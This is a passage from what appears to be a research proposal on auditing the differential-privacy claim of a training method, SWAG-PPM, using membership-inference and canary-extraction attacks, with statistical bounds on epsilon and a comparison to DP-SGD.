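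If SWAG-PPM works as claimed, the full method will leak less than the version with shuffled weights, especially for canaries that ordinary training memorises. If the weights mostly miss memorised records, the two will leak about equally. If stopping early gives the same accuracy and leakage, an agency could avoid two rounds of training and hundreds of draws.

### Attacks on the most exposed records

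For a membership test, the attacker would compare the probability that the released network assigns to a canary's code with the probability under networks trained without that canary. The other training runs could supply these reference networks. *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2025), citing Aerni's work, points out that a low loss alone is not enough because it does not measure how vulnerable a particular record is.

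SWAG itself can reduce the computation the attack needs. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) fits a SWAG distribution to one fine-tuning run and uses its draws in place of many separately trained reference networks. The attack worked very well against models that handle both images and text. The draws' average scores closely matched those of real reference networks, but how well their spread matched depended on an extra scale setting. This is further reason to doubt that SWAG's default spread supplies the right amount of privacy noise.

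Each attack should be run on several models trained independently with the same method. Sampling many models from one SWAG distribution would not be enough, because they all come from the same training run and may have memorised the same canary.

The main result should be the leakage for the most exposed group of canaries, measured at a low false-alarm rate. An average over all canaries could hide a serious problem. If 5% of canaries were fully exposed and the others completely safe, the overall AUC would be only about 0.53. Choosing the most exposed group after seeing the results would exaggerate the leak, so the auditor could use half of the runs to find that group and the other half to measure its leakage.

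### How much the results could prove

If the attacker recovers none of 300 secrets, the 95% upper limit on the extraction rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The calculation applies to each group separately, so every group needs 300 canaries. With only ten in a group, finding no leaks would still be consistent with a leak rate of up to 26%. The calculation treats the canaries as independent, but those in the same run share a network and may leak together.

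Correct guesses are more informative than failed ones. If an attacker makes one guess for each of 300 single-copy canaries, with 100,000 possible secrets for each, the expected number of correct guesses is at most 0.23 at an ε of 4.35 and a δ of 0. Two correct guesses would have a probability of only about 2%, so they would be evidence against the stated ε.

A membership test provides evidence about ε even when no secret can be extracted. Differential privacy requires the detection rate to be at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. Suppose the attack detects 60% of the canaries in the training data and wrongly flags 0.5% of those outside it. If δ is negligible, then

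ε ≥ ln(0.60 / 0.005) ≈ 4.8

This estimate is above SWAG-PPM's ε of 4.35, which would allow a detection rate of at most 39%. However, it ignores sampling error, which is large here because a 0.5% false-alarm rate is only five false alarms with 300 canaries in training and 1,000 outside it. Allowing for chance in both rates reduces the lower limit on ε to about 4.0, which is consistent with 4.35. With 10,000 outside canaries, the limit would be about 4.5. Adding outside canaries takes little compute because no network has to train on them.

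The same result would be much more damaging to DP-SGD. With a Gaussian guarantee, a detection rate of 60% at 0.5% false alarms implies a μ of 2.8, or an ε of about 14 at a δ of 10⁻⁴. A Gaussian guarantee that matches an ε of 4 would allow a detection rate of only 6% at the same false-alarm rate. Auditors can use this stricter test on DP-SGD because its accounting gives the whole privacy curve. SWAG-PPM has no established curve, so it would pass an audit more easily.

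A method that Thomas Steinke and two co-authors published in 2023 also gives a valid limit from a single training run. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it. The attacker then guesses the outcomes and may skip the uncertain ones. If training satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which limits the total number of correct guesses. At an ε of 4.35 this maximum is 98.7%, so even an attacker who made no mistakes would need 234 guesses to contradict the claimed ε with 95% confidence.

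Later methods, including *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), aim to get more information from a single training run. *UniAud* (2025) tested its approach with about 2,000 canaries on models with a formal ε of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and on models trained without differential privacy. Because SWAG-PPM is slow to train, a single-run audit would be a useful first check before the larger experiment.

No experiment of this kind could confirm the formal cap, because to show that the extraction rate for a nine-digit number is below 8 × 10⁻⁸, an auditor would need to test nearly 40 million canaries and extract none of them.
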